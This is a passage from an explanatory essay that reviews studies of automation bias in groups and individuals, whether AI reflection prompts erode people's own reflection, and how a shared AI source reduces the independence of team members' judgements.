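| 95% | 62.2% | 73.8% | 0.8 | 12.4 |

The break-even point is only a rough estimate because participants' scores varied a lot. A calculation from that spread puts it between about 30% and 78%.

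The bigger problem is that the rates would change with a stronger system. The last row describes people who reject so much good advice from a system that is right 95% of the time that they would score higher by accepting all of it. Chiang's participants had reason to be sceptical, because the practice cases showed them that COMPAS was no better than they were (62.5% against 63.1%). People who work with a strong system every day would accept most of its advice even when alone, so groups would have much less to gain. If individuals rejected 3% of the right advice and groups 1%, while groups still followed 15 points more of the wrong advice, the break-even would rise to 0.15/0.17, or 88%. Individuals would then be more accurate than groups when using an AI system that is right 85% of the time.

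The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. At the experiment's rates and with 95% accuracy, groups follow about 16 more pieces of right advice for every additional piece of wrong advice. That ratio is excellent for choosing meeting times, but poor if following a wrong answer means shipping an unsafe product and rejecting a right one means an hour of extra checking.

Evidence from people working alone suggests that a good AI system often helps more than it harms. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI system beat unassisted reviewers on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes and gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

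Stronger AI systems also make fewer glaring errors, so a larger share of their mistakes are subtle. If groups overrule a system mainly when one member is sure it is wrong, they will catch the glaring errors but miss the subtle ones. A long run of correct answers may make people less careful too. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A team of specialists should therefore do better than a team of beginners, but hardly well enough to rely on. The review considers it plausible, though not yet directly tested, that fluent, confident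 language worsens automation bias.

### Groups that had answered first

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. They gave 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 working alone and 24 in in-person groups of four. The students saw prewritten answers from a mock AI chatbot, which got the first nine puzzles right and six of the last ten wrong, an overall accuracy of 68%.

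Everyone first wrote down a private answer. Some groups then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. Others talked for one minute, settled on a group answer, saw the AI's answer, and had one more minute to decide.

Students working alone with the AI finished with 69.1% of the puzzles right. Groups that saw the AI answer first reached 78.9%, and groups that talked first reached 75.0%. Neither group score was significantly higher than the AI's. Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Groups that talked first were the least likely to do this, but they also rejected more of the right advice.

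The sample is very small. The paper describes six groups, but its statistics fit seven, three that saw the AI's advice first and four that talked first. The finding about automation bias comes from about 40 group decisions on which the AI was wrong. These results don't justify recommending either order, because the two kinds of group differed by less than one puzzle in their average final scores, and the groups that saw the advice first had begun with better private answers and had twice as long to consider the advice.

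The scoring also favoured groups. A group that saw the AI first counted as initially right only if its members' private answers, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer, so usually more than one member had found the solution. A person working alone could count as right after a lucky guess among four options, which is easy to give up. But this is also a real advantage of groups, because someone who knows that a colleague independently reached the same answer has good reason to stand by it.

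In Natali and colleagues' study, the groups that talked first made fewer errors after discussion, but the AI answer reduced errors more. Their private answers contained 38 errors, which fell to 32 after discussion and to 19 after a minute with the AI answer. The researchers nevertheless conclude that discussion with peers was the most powerful boost to performance.

Experts can be even harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, explanations and confidence scores of two AI teammates, and then made its final choice. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%.

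That low rate leaves out cases in which a team had no first answer or little confidence in it, which were about half of the total. Teams then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. The newer measure of over-reliance does not count the wrong answers they accepted, because the teams had no right answer to lose. Teams learned during the tournament. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. The tournament shows that experts in teams can resist bad advice, but it had no solo players for comparison, so it does not show whether working in a team helped them.

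### What agreement does to people

The quiz teams struggled most when an AI system's wrong answer matched the other system's or their own. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose from 1.7% to more than 10%. When one system repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested 348 people who made decisions alone, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each participant made 50 predictions about people's incomes, about reoffending, or about whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again, giving their own answer before seeing the advice. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

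People were much more likely to keep their own right answer when one of three advisers dissented from a wrong majority. When all three advisers were wrong, people kept it 21% of the time in the income task, 42% in the reoffending task and 32% in the dating task. With one dissenter, those figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%. With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but a 3–2 split mostly confused people. Their confidence fell in two of the three tasks, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

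People were also less likely to accept good advice when the advisers disagreed. In the income task, they corrected 90% of their mistakes when all three advisers gave the right answer, but only 46% when two did. So a dissenting adviser, like deciding alone instead of in a group, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the splits at random, either. Whether the advisers agreed depended on the case, and the cases on which they all agreed probably differed in other ways.

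Independent advisers who agree are more likely to be right, so people have a sensible reason to follow a unanimous panel. In a team, though, agreement may not be independent. If three colleagues repeat the conclusion of the same AI summary, a fourth hears four voices in favour, including the AI's, that all come from one source. Some of Chiang's groups did this on a small scale when members reposted the algorithm's prediction in the chat.

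### When a partner can see

Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, found that students relied less on AI when they worked with a partner than when they worked alone, the opposite of what would happen if responsibility were simply diluted as people joined. Ten pairs of computer science students worked on programming problems in three ways: each alone with an AI assistant, together with one shared assistant, and together with an assistant each. The AI wrote an estimated 23.1% of the code when students worked alone, 1.4% when they shared an assistant and 1.2% when each partner had one. They completed about the same amount of work in all three conditions.

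Several students attributed this to being seen. One did not want to be looked down on by a partner for "being reliant on AI". Students rated their sense of responsibility for understanding the AI's suggestions at 6.05 out of 7 with the shared assistant, against 2.80 when alone.

Embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation, though. With personal assistants, students felt as little responsibility as when they worked alone (2.60), yet they used as little AI-written code as with the shared one. Having somebody to talk to may have been enough to reduce their use of it. The one pair that barely talked took 56% of its code from the AI, and one of the two said it "just came out of habit". The experiment was about learning, and using less AI code is not the same as catching AI errors. The estimate for students working alone is also very uncertain, with a margin from 4% to 67%. Still, people can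 feel more responsible when they work together and can see each other's use of the AI. In Skitka's crews and Chiang's groups, the machine's output went to everyone at once, and nobody could see who had checked it.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between these studies is whether people committed to a private answer before seeing the machine's. Natali's students and Gor's teams did, but Chiang's groups saw the machine's answer together with the case, and Skitka's crews heard from the aid as events happened. People who answer first can tell when they disagree with the machine, while those who see its answer first may never find out what they would have thought.

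The measures also differ. Chiang and colleagues used the older measure of over-reliance, while Natali and Gor used the newer one, which leaves out cases where people were wrong to begin with. People without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, so Chiang's figures must include many such cases. The 68% in one study and the 1.7% in another are therefore not comparable, but groups can still be compared with individuals within each study.

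Gor and colleagues held one tournament in person and one online, and found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often teams switched to an AI answer. Having a stake in the result and knowing the subject may matter more than being in the same room, since strangers typing to each other for a $0.40 bonus have little reason to argue a point. None of these experiments used colleagues who had worked together for years and had a manager among them.

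Results probably also depend a good deal on the task. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a particular defendant will not reoffend. A group can catch a mistake only if at least one member can recognise it, which was rarely possible in Chiang's experiment. The flight crews, by contrast, had gauges in plain view that showed the right answer, but too often neither person looked at them.

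Project teams face both situations. If an AI system adds up a budget wrongly, one person with the right figures can settle the matter, provided that somebody checks the spreadsheet. If it predicts that a client will renew a contract, nobody on the team can prove it wrong, and members who disagree will be much more tempted to let the AI's answer decide.

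## Whether prompted reflection replaces a person's own

Even if an AI system only asks questions, and asks excellent ones, a team could think hard about each one and still slowly lose the ability or inclination to come up with such questions itself.

People often treat this worry as obvious. It rests on four premises, and each of them can fail on its own:

1. Reflection is valuable partly because of the work it takes: noticing that something is off, choosing a question, interpreting what one finds and deciding what to do.
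2. An AI prompt does some of that work.
3. People do not spend the saved effort on other thinking.
4. With repetition, they lose the skill or the habit of starting to reflect unprompted.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that people do less valuable thinking while they are being prompted. According to premise 4, this loss lasts after the prompts stop.

### The same question from a colleague

Suppose two teams are about to approve the same project plan. In one, an AI system asks, "Which part of this plan are we least sure of?" In the other, a colleague, Priya, asks the same question at the same moment. Both teams talk for ten minutes, realise that nobody has confirmed a supplier's delivery date, and postpone the decision.

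Priya's four teammates, like everyone in the other team, noticed nothing and chose no question. Few people would say that her question made their thinking less valuable. They still had to interpret and decide, and that was enough to find the problem. So reflection prompted by an outside question is not worthless to those who answer it, whoever asks.

A team member who notices a gap in a plan and asks about it gets some practice at noticing gaps. She can also explain what made her uneasy, which may be more useful than the question, and a different colleague may ask the next week. When an AI system asks instead, nobody gets that practice. The team loses roughly one person's chance to practise with each AI question, and only if someone would have noticed the gap otherwise. That is a small loss in one meeting, but it could add up to fifty missed chances over a year of weekly meetings. A team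 whose conscientious manager asks every question has much the same problem, so this part of the worry is about one party always doing the asking, which an AI system is unusually well placed to do.

A little evidence from tutoring bears on whether people benefit less from help when a machine drafts it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms of LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, supervised by human tutors. After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from 1.4 points in the tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. But pupils do not seem to have benefited less because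 a machine drafted the help.

### How much of the work a prompt does

It is hard to deny that prompts do some of the work. They differ a lot, however, in which part they do:

| What people see | Work the AI system does | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder to reflect | Choosing the moment | Nearly everything |
| A question about their project | Noticing and choosing the question | Interpreting and deciding |
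| A question plus a ready-made alternative | Noticing, choosing the question and some interpreting | Comparing and deciding |
| An answer to their own instruction | Interpreting, and sometimes deciding | Noticing and choosing the question |

Most research on AI and thinking fits the last row. A student who types a problem into ChatGPT has already noticed that she needs help and worked out what to ask. When an AI prompts her, it does those two steps and leaves the rest to her. Studies of AI-generated answers are therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI prompts, even when the results are dramatic.

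One experiment with teams varied how much of the work the machine did. Naik, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Providing tailored reflection instructions in collaborative learning using large language models*, studied 130 students in 44 teams, nearly all of three people, in a university course on cloud computing. The teams spent 80 minutes designing a database. After each of three tasks, a chat program asked them to evaluate their solution against a design principle. Fourteen teams did only this. Another 15 also had to invent an alternative solution and compare it with their own. The remaining 15 received an alternative that GPT-4 had written by altering their solution, and only had to compare the two. All the students took the same test before and after.

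On average, the three groups learned about equally well, but the effect depended on what students already knew. Among students who scored below the median on the first test, average scores rose from 47 to 75 out of 100 with GPT-4's alternative, and from 40 to 63 when students had to invent one. The difference was significant after adjusting for first-test scores. Students above the median scored slightly higher on the second test when they invented the alternative (78 against 73), but that difference was only marginal, and scores in both of these groups fell slightly from the first test.

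A beginner who cannot think of a sensible alternative loses nothing when an AI supplies one. If premises 1 and 2 describe a real loss, it probably affects people who know enough to do the work themselves. A late-2026 model would write better alternatives than GPT-4, so it should help beginners more and leave experts less to add.

Studies of AI systems that ask questions instead of giving answers have had mixed results. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites one study in which people were better at spotting flaws in reasoning when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions, and others in which questions made people more engaged but didn't teach them more.

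### People who would not have reflected anyway

A prompt can replace a person's own reflection only if the person would have reflected without it, and often they would not have. In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, none of the 37 students in the group that wasn't asked for an alternative mentioned one in the chat after the reflection question. Even students explicitly told to invent one averaged less than half a message about it.

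Other observers have a similar impression. Paulo Carvalho, who studies learning, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* that after a mistake "a natural thing to do is to give up and move on". *The Role of Reflection in AI-Driven Learning* (2025), an opinion piece from AACSB, an association of business schools, argues that many students struggle to reflect partly because they have had little practice.

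Sakib, Rayasam and colleagues (*ReflecToMeet*, 2025) interviewed ten students about group projects before building their system for reflection between meetings. Five said their motivation rose after each meeting, then faded until the next meeting or a deadline. Three stayed motivated without reminders. One student had a great idea on the bus, expected to remember it, and could not recall it when it was needed. That student had reflected without a prompt, but a question the same evening might have saved the idea.

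The strength of this objection depends on how often a person would review their work unprompted. Suppose one person would do so in 2 weeks out of 10, but answers a weekly AI prompt in 8 out of 10. Even if the prompts replace all her own reviews, she gains as long as a prompted review is worth more than a quarter (2/8) of an unprompted one. Her colleague answers prompts equally often but would have reviewed his work in 7 weeks out of 10 without them, so he gains only if a prompted review is worth more than 7/8 of an unprompted one. The same prompt can therefore help her and harm him, and a study that reports only averages will not show this difference.

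This is a strong reply to the worry, but it applies only to the present. If the prompts also gradually lead her to drop the two reviews she starts herself, she will be worse off than before once the prompts stop.

### Structured and unstructured prompts over five days

ReflecToMeet itself is often a natural exhibit for the defence. Thirty students worked in 15 pairs to design a poster, with a meeting on the first day and another on the fifth. Each pair belonged to one of three groups of ten students, and everyone wrote a short reflection every day:

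- The regular group answered a factual question that GPT-4o-mini had tailored to the project, such as what progress they had made that day.
- The deeper group answered that question and another about how or why, for instance why a difficulty had come up and what either partner had assumed.
- The control group saw a general statement, such as "Every step forward comes with its own set of hurdles", with a few topics to consider. Everyone in this group saw the same text.

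The regular group averaged 3.72 out of 5 on a combined scale of preparedness, confidence and the perceived value of reflecting, compared with 3.85 for the deeper group and 3.39 for the control group. The deeper group gave the highest ratings for drawing lessons from the work and planning new strategies. The three groups did not differ in how well they felt the prompts helped them recall what they had done. The final meeting averaged 25.1 minutes in the regular group, 29.6 in the deeper group and 36.7 in the control group.

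These results favour structured prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether prompts replace a person's own reflection. The experiment compared precise prompts with vague ones. The control students also got a prompt every morning, so no group had to remember to reflect on its own.

Unlike the control group, the two structured groups also received recaps and could read their partners' answers. Nobody was allowed to communicate outside the two meetings, whereas colleagues in an office would have messaged each other. These study conditions probably explain much of the difference in meeting length. One control student said, "We spent the first half just figuring out what each of us had done."

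Sakib and colleagues did not assess the posters, so apart from meeting length the comparison depends on students' own ratings. Some of the published standard deviations are about 0.1, but the smallest nonzero value ten people could produce by answering two questions on a five-point scale is about 0.15. The paper may mislabel these figures or leave out a step in the calculation, and either way the small differences between groups deserve little weight.

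In a follow-up, *ReflectEd* (Sakib, Tarin and colleagues, 2026), 20 students did a similar task over seven days, again with GPT-4o-mini. Half had a regular series of prompts, and half had a deeper series with an extra planning exercise on the sixth day. On the fifth day, coders rated the deeper group's reflections at 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.20 for the regular group. The deeper group could also see a partner's earlier reflection that day, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference. The deeper group also completed only 80% of its reflections, compared with 97% for the regular group, and took longer over each. The two papers print some of the same participants' remarks word for word and report the same average age, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

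In both studies the AI always started the exchange, and neither study included a group that reflected without prompts. A stronger model could tailor its questions better, but it would not make up for the lack of that group.

### Where the saved effort goes

Cognitive offloading often frees people to think about something else. A treasurer who lets a spreadsheet add up the figures can spend her time asking why travel costs doubled. Premise 3 is that AI does not free people in this way, and the best-known support for this premise comes from classrooms and offices.

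Zhang, Sun and An (2025), in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, observed 22 design students in Shenzhen over three debates, with five speakers on each side. Each team had one laptop with ChatGPT 3.5 and ten minutes to prepare. In interviews afterwards, one student said that ChatGPT gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase". Another felt that they had paid more attention to ChatGPT's text than to their opponents. A third said that once a team had built on ChatGPT's framework, its theory seemed complete and members unconsciously resisted new ideas. The third remark is closest to premise 3, because the team still had time to think but did not want to use it.

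Other students described the reverse. One said that the team strengthened its own opinions by first criticising each of the AI's. Another recalled a group with no ideas that started talking once it had ChatGPT's suggestions. After ChatGPT made mistakes, a third trusted it less and went back to thinking without it.

The remark about skipping the thinking phase comes from one student describing one team. Zhang and colleagues studied no debates without ChatGPT for comparison, and the format left little time for thought anyway. Teams had only ten minutes to prepare, and ChatGPT's average answer, at 640 words, takes nearly three minutes to read. A current model would give shorter answers on request and make fewer mistakes. Students would then have more time to think, but they would also see fewer of the errors that prompted one student to go back to thinking.

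The larger study is a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. According to Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, they asked 319 people in jobs from social work to programming for three examples each of using AI at work, and collected more than 900. People who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported less critical thinking.

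The headline of that article goes well beyond the survey, which didn't test anyone's skills or follow anyone over time. People may also trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought, and someone who has stopped thinking critically is not the best judge of whether they have. Lee and colleagues saw the reduction in critical thinking especially in routine and low-stakes work, where thinking less can be sensible. They also describe effort moving from doing the task to overseeing it. This counts against premise 3, since overseeing is a kind of thinking, although the shift may be worse for someone who needed practice at the task.

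Gabriella Kellerman, a partner at Boston Consulting Group who has researched how employees respond to AI, says in *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?* (Dunham, 2026) that she has seen over-reliance on AI for specific tasks but no general distaste for effort. If anything, her research found people working with AI at an intensity beyond their natural capacity.

Premise 3 has a further problem when the AI system asks questions, because questions usually demand effort from people rather than saving it, as answers do. In ReflecToMeet, the deeper group reported more mental demand than either of the other groups, so whatever the prompts replaced, people were still making a mental effort.

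The drawback of a question is more often the time it takes. *Generating Situated Reflection Triggers about Alternative Solution Paths* (Naik, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier pilot with 34 students from the same kind of course. When a team entered a database command, ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, sometimes sent a "reflection trigger", a message that proposed alternatives and asked the team to compare them. Of the 22 students who received these messages, 19 finished the first task and 17 the second, while all 12 students in the control group finished both. But on the hard third task, 17 of the 22 finished, compared with 3 of the 12. Test scores rose equally in both groups.

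These results don't establish that early reflection pays off later. Students worked in threes, so the control group contained about four teams, and the three students in it who finished were probably one team. The students with triggers also knew more at the start. Some triggers were poor. If a team had already found the best solution, any alternative was necessarily worse, and students complained that the messages sometimes had nothing to do with their discussion. A late-2026 system that followed the conversation could avoid the irrelevant triggers.

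*Benefit or Bottleneck?*, the Carnegie Mellon paper behind the headline that reflection prompts slow learning, shows more clearly how much time these prompts take. Carvalho and his colleague Michael Asher gave adults eight minutes to practise Python, a programming language, with AI feedback. One group could go straight on to the next problem, while the other first had to type an explanation of what had gone wrong. Explaining doubled the time spent on feedback, cut the amount of practice by 40%, and improved no measure of performance. People who kept practising did better at the end of the session and had a small, non-significant lead on new kinds of problems.

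This finding comes from a comparison of reflection with more practice among beginners under a short time limit. It does not show that prompts weaken people's own reflection, but it suggests that a team should consider how long prompts take, because a question in a meeting takes up everyone's time.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) give the clearest statement of premise 3 in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberate reasoning. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the person keeps control of the problem. The treasurer with the spreadsheet is offloading, but she would be surrendering if she pasted the accounts into a chatbot and read out its assessment of them.

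In one study, 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but a quick check shows that it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge), which was set up to give some wrong answers.

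Kyle Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Time pressure and rewards for accuracy changed people's overall performance, but faulty answers hurt it in every condition. Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered to AI more if they trusted it more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

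Shaw and Nave do not consider surrender irrational in itself. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that the AI system was wrong half the time in these experiments. A late-2026 model would solve such puzzles reliably, so people who deferred to it would score very well but, by the same definition, surrender just as much.

Reflection often starts with noticing that one does not know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. But the AI system in the study was almost always wrong by design, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

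Both experiments tested individuals who received answers. An AI system that asks "What are we least sure of?" invites people to admit ignorance, so it might well have the opposite effect.

### What remains when the AI is gone

None of the evidence so far concerns a lasting loss of people's own reflection. In Dunham's article, Steven Shaw describes a plausible way it could happen. People who are more productive or get a good result after following an AI system's answer tend to do it again until it becomes a habit, a process psychologists call operant conditioning. The same could happen with an AI system's questions. If the system always raises the awkward points in time, a team member gets no reward for raising them first.

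But repeated prompts can also teach people to reflect on their own. Someone who often hears "What are we assuming?" in meetings may start to ask it unprompted. Driving instructors, editors and good managers all prompt people in the hope that they will eventually prompt themselves. Finding out whether an AI system's prompts teach people to reflect or replace their own reflection requires taking the system away and testing them afterwards.

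The best-known evidence from education is a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, summarised in AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*. Students with GPT-4 did much better on practice problems, but once the researchers took it away, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. They had apparently asked for answers and copied them. A second version of the tutor, which gave step-by-step hints instead of answers, largely eliminated the harm.

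*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without such a loss. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of cognitive surrender, but data on time and knowledge do not show how students were thinking. In a classroom study, *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026), Eason Chen found that students who used a conversational chatbot more did worse in exams, while use of a structured tool for reviewing proofs showed no such pattern. The chatbot may not have caused the worse results, because struggling students have more reason to ask for help.

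A trial with a better-designed tutor had a different result. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* compares an AI tutor with conventional teaching software among more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who took a test one week later. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions but got more of them right. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, those who also had to master each skill before moving on scored about 3 percentage points higher on the later test than students with conventional software, a small gain rather than a lasting loss.

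So the harm appears when an AI system gives answers and mostly disappears when it gives hints. This is somewhat reassuring, because hints are much closer to AI prompts. But these studies tested individuals, not teams, on school subjects, usually over weeks or months. Most of the AI systems gave answers at least some of the time, and none of the studies measured reflection.

These trials also share a limitation that more or longer trials of the same kind would not fix. People take the exam without the AI system, but each question is itself a prompt for what to think about. A student could get full marks and never again notice a problem that nobody had pointed out, which is the loss premise 4 predicts.

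*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) points out that many studies of reflection and AI-assisted writing measure results in the same session, that fewer use delayed tests, and that the field may therefore overestimate its effects. Measuring results only in the same session would also miss harm that builds up slowly.

### An experiment that could settle premise 4

To test whether people lose the habit of starting to reflect, researchers would have to create situations in which nobody asks them anything. They could borrow from the flight simulations, in which Skitka planted events that the automated aid would not announce. Teams that had agreed to take part would work on real projects for six months, with random assignment to four groups:

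- An AI system asks a question about the project every week.
- A different team member has to think of the question each week.
- A fixed form asks the same general questions every week.
- Nobody prompts the team.

The second group tests Priya's case, in which people take turns noticing. The fixed form shows whether any effect comes from AI or from any regular prompting. *Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly compared AI-guided reflection with a questionnaire and with no reflection among students.

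Before the six months begin, the researchers would plant a few problems in each team's documents, such as two conflicting deadlines, and record how many the team raises. They would repeat this after the prompts stop, and again a month later to see whether people recover. The prompts should stop abruptly, because fading them out is a possible remedy and the study would then be testing that too.

The unprompted teams are needed for comparison because any team may grow less watchful over six months. If the AI-prompted teams end up raising fewer problems than at the start, and decline more than the unprompted teams, premise 4 is true at least for that kind of prompt. If they return to their starting level, the prompts did no lasting harm. If they finish above it and the unprompted teams do not, they learned something from the prompts.

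The study would need about 144 teams, with 36 in each of four groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one problem between two groups, assuming that teams raise three of six planted problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The largest team experiment on AI reflection prompts described here had less than a third as many teams, but a company that sells meeting software could run a study of that size.

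At the end, the researchers should give each team the same documents and ask it to look for mistakes. Teams that find problems only when asked have lost the habit of checking but kept the skill, so a recurring calendar reminder might be enough to help them. A reminder would not restore the skill in teams that can no longer find the problems even when asked.

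## Why a team needs views formed separately

A team can lose the benefit of having several views even if every member keeps the habit and skill of reflecting and answers each AI prompt carefully. Five sensible views based on the same AI summary add little to one another. If the summary left out a licence fee, all five cost estimates will probably be too low, and comparing them will not reveal the omission.

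Independence in this sense is a property of the group, not of any one member. Members' views are independent when knowing one person's mistake doesn't help predict anyone else's.

### How much five opinions are worth

Five colleagues each estimate how many days a software migration will take. None of them consistently estimates too high or too low, and a typical estimate is off by about 10 days, so the variance (the average squared error) is 100. The team uses the average of the five estimates for its plan.

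If *n* people are equally good, each with variance *s*², and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*, then

variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The first part, *s*²*r*, comes from whatever the members have in common. Averaging cannot remove it, because it pushes everyone's estimate the same way. The rest of the error is individual, and averaging divides its variance by *n* because high guesses cancel low ones.

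With *r* = 0, the variance of the average is 100/5 = 20, a typical error of about 4.5 days. With *r* = 0.5, it is 50 + 50/5 = 60, or about 7.7 days. One person's estimate has a variance of 100, so these five people are equivalent to 100/60, or about 1.7, independent people. Adding five more colleagues would lower the variance only to 55, and no number of colleagues could lower it below 50.

The same arithmetic applies to committees that vote. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if members' votes have a correlation of 0.1, the vote share in a committee of a thousand varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. If a situation misleads most members, the majority gets it wrong however large the committee is.

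An AI prompt can have this effect even if it doesn't contain an estimate. The Monday question about the launch date made everyone focus on the tasks, so they all overlooked the trade fair.

### When a shared source is still worth having

A shared source can also make each member's estimates more accurate, and the formula gives the improvement needed to offset the correlation. If an AI system raises *r* from 0 to 0.5 in the team of five, each person's variance has to fall from 100 to below 33, and their typical error from 10 days to less than 5.8, before the team's average improves.

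Colleagues rarely start with *r* at zero, though, because they read the same reports and sit in the same meetings. If *r* was already 0.2, the team's variance was 36, and the team does better with the assistant as long as each person's variance falls below 60, a cut of about 23% in the typical error. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports gains of that size. People with a forecasting assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than people whose chatbot gave no forecasts. A person working alone benefits from any improvement, so each member may have good reason to consult the assistant even when the team would do better if some did not.

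He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured individual accuracy and shared mistakes among 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital. The novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans, some with help from an AI system that predicts malignancy. AI help during training made their own diagnoses more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But it was associated with more shared mistakes than AI help during diagnosis, and shared mistakes limit the gain from combining several people's judgements. In a second experiment, novices who had used the AI system while diagnosing patients later shared fewer mistakes when they worked without it, so learning from the same system does not always lead people to make the same mistakes.

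Giving each colleague a different AI system may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes/no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the method inflates the figure for the models because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any source. The models are also about two years old. Newer ones make smaller errors, which helps the team, but those errors could be just as correlated.

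*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgements. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI system's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI system judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. The paper uses more than 41,000 recorded judgements, on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, to calculate how well each arrangement would have done. Separate judgement did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

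Separate judgement did better because people are reluctant to change their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person working unaided reached the correct answer 71% of the time. Separate judgement did worse when the AI system was wrong. Advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the second person sided with the right answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases that fool an AI system often fool people too. Separate judgement also used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage comes from extra labour.

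### Facts that only one person holds

Averaging works for numbers, but most team decisions depend on facts that are spread among the members. In a hidden profile task, a group can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Psychologists have used these tasks since the 1980s, and groups usually do badly at them.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the November 2026 experiment mentioned above, had groups of three choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

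| Number of "exceptional" ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the four ratings everyone saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Visible to the first member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Visible to the second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Visible to the third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In all ten ratings | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, for good reason. A vote at the start would end in a three-way tie, and if the members discussed only the information they all had, they would favour C, one of the two wrong answers.

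Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already knows, partly because of chance. If each person mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people mostly share facts that support the option they already prefer. According to a theory that Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) draw on in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, groups also negotiate over their first preferences instead of exchanging information, and people give less weight to a fact that only one member has seen because nobody else can confirm it.

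### A facilitator that did not know the answer

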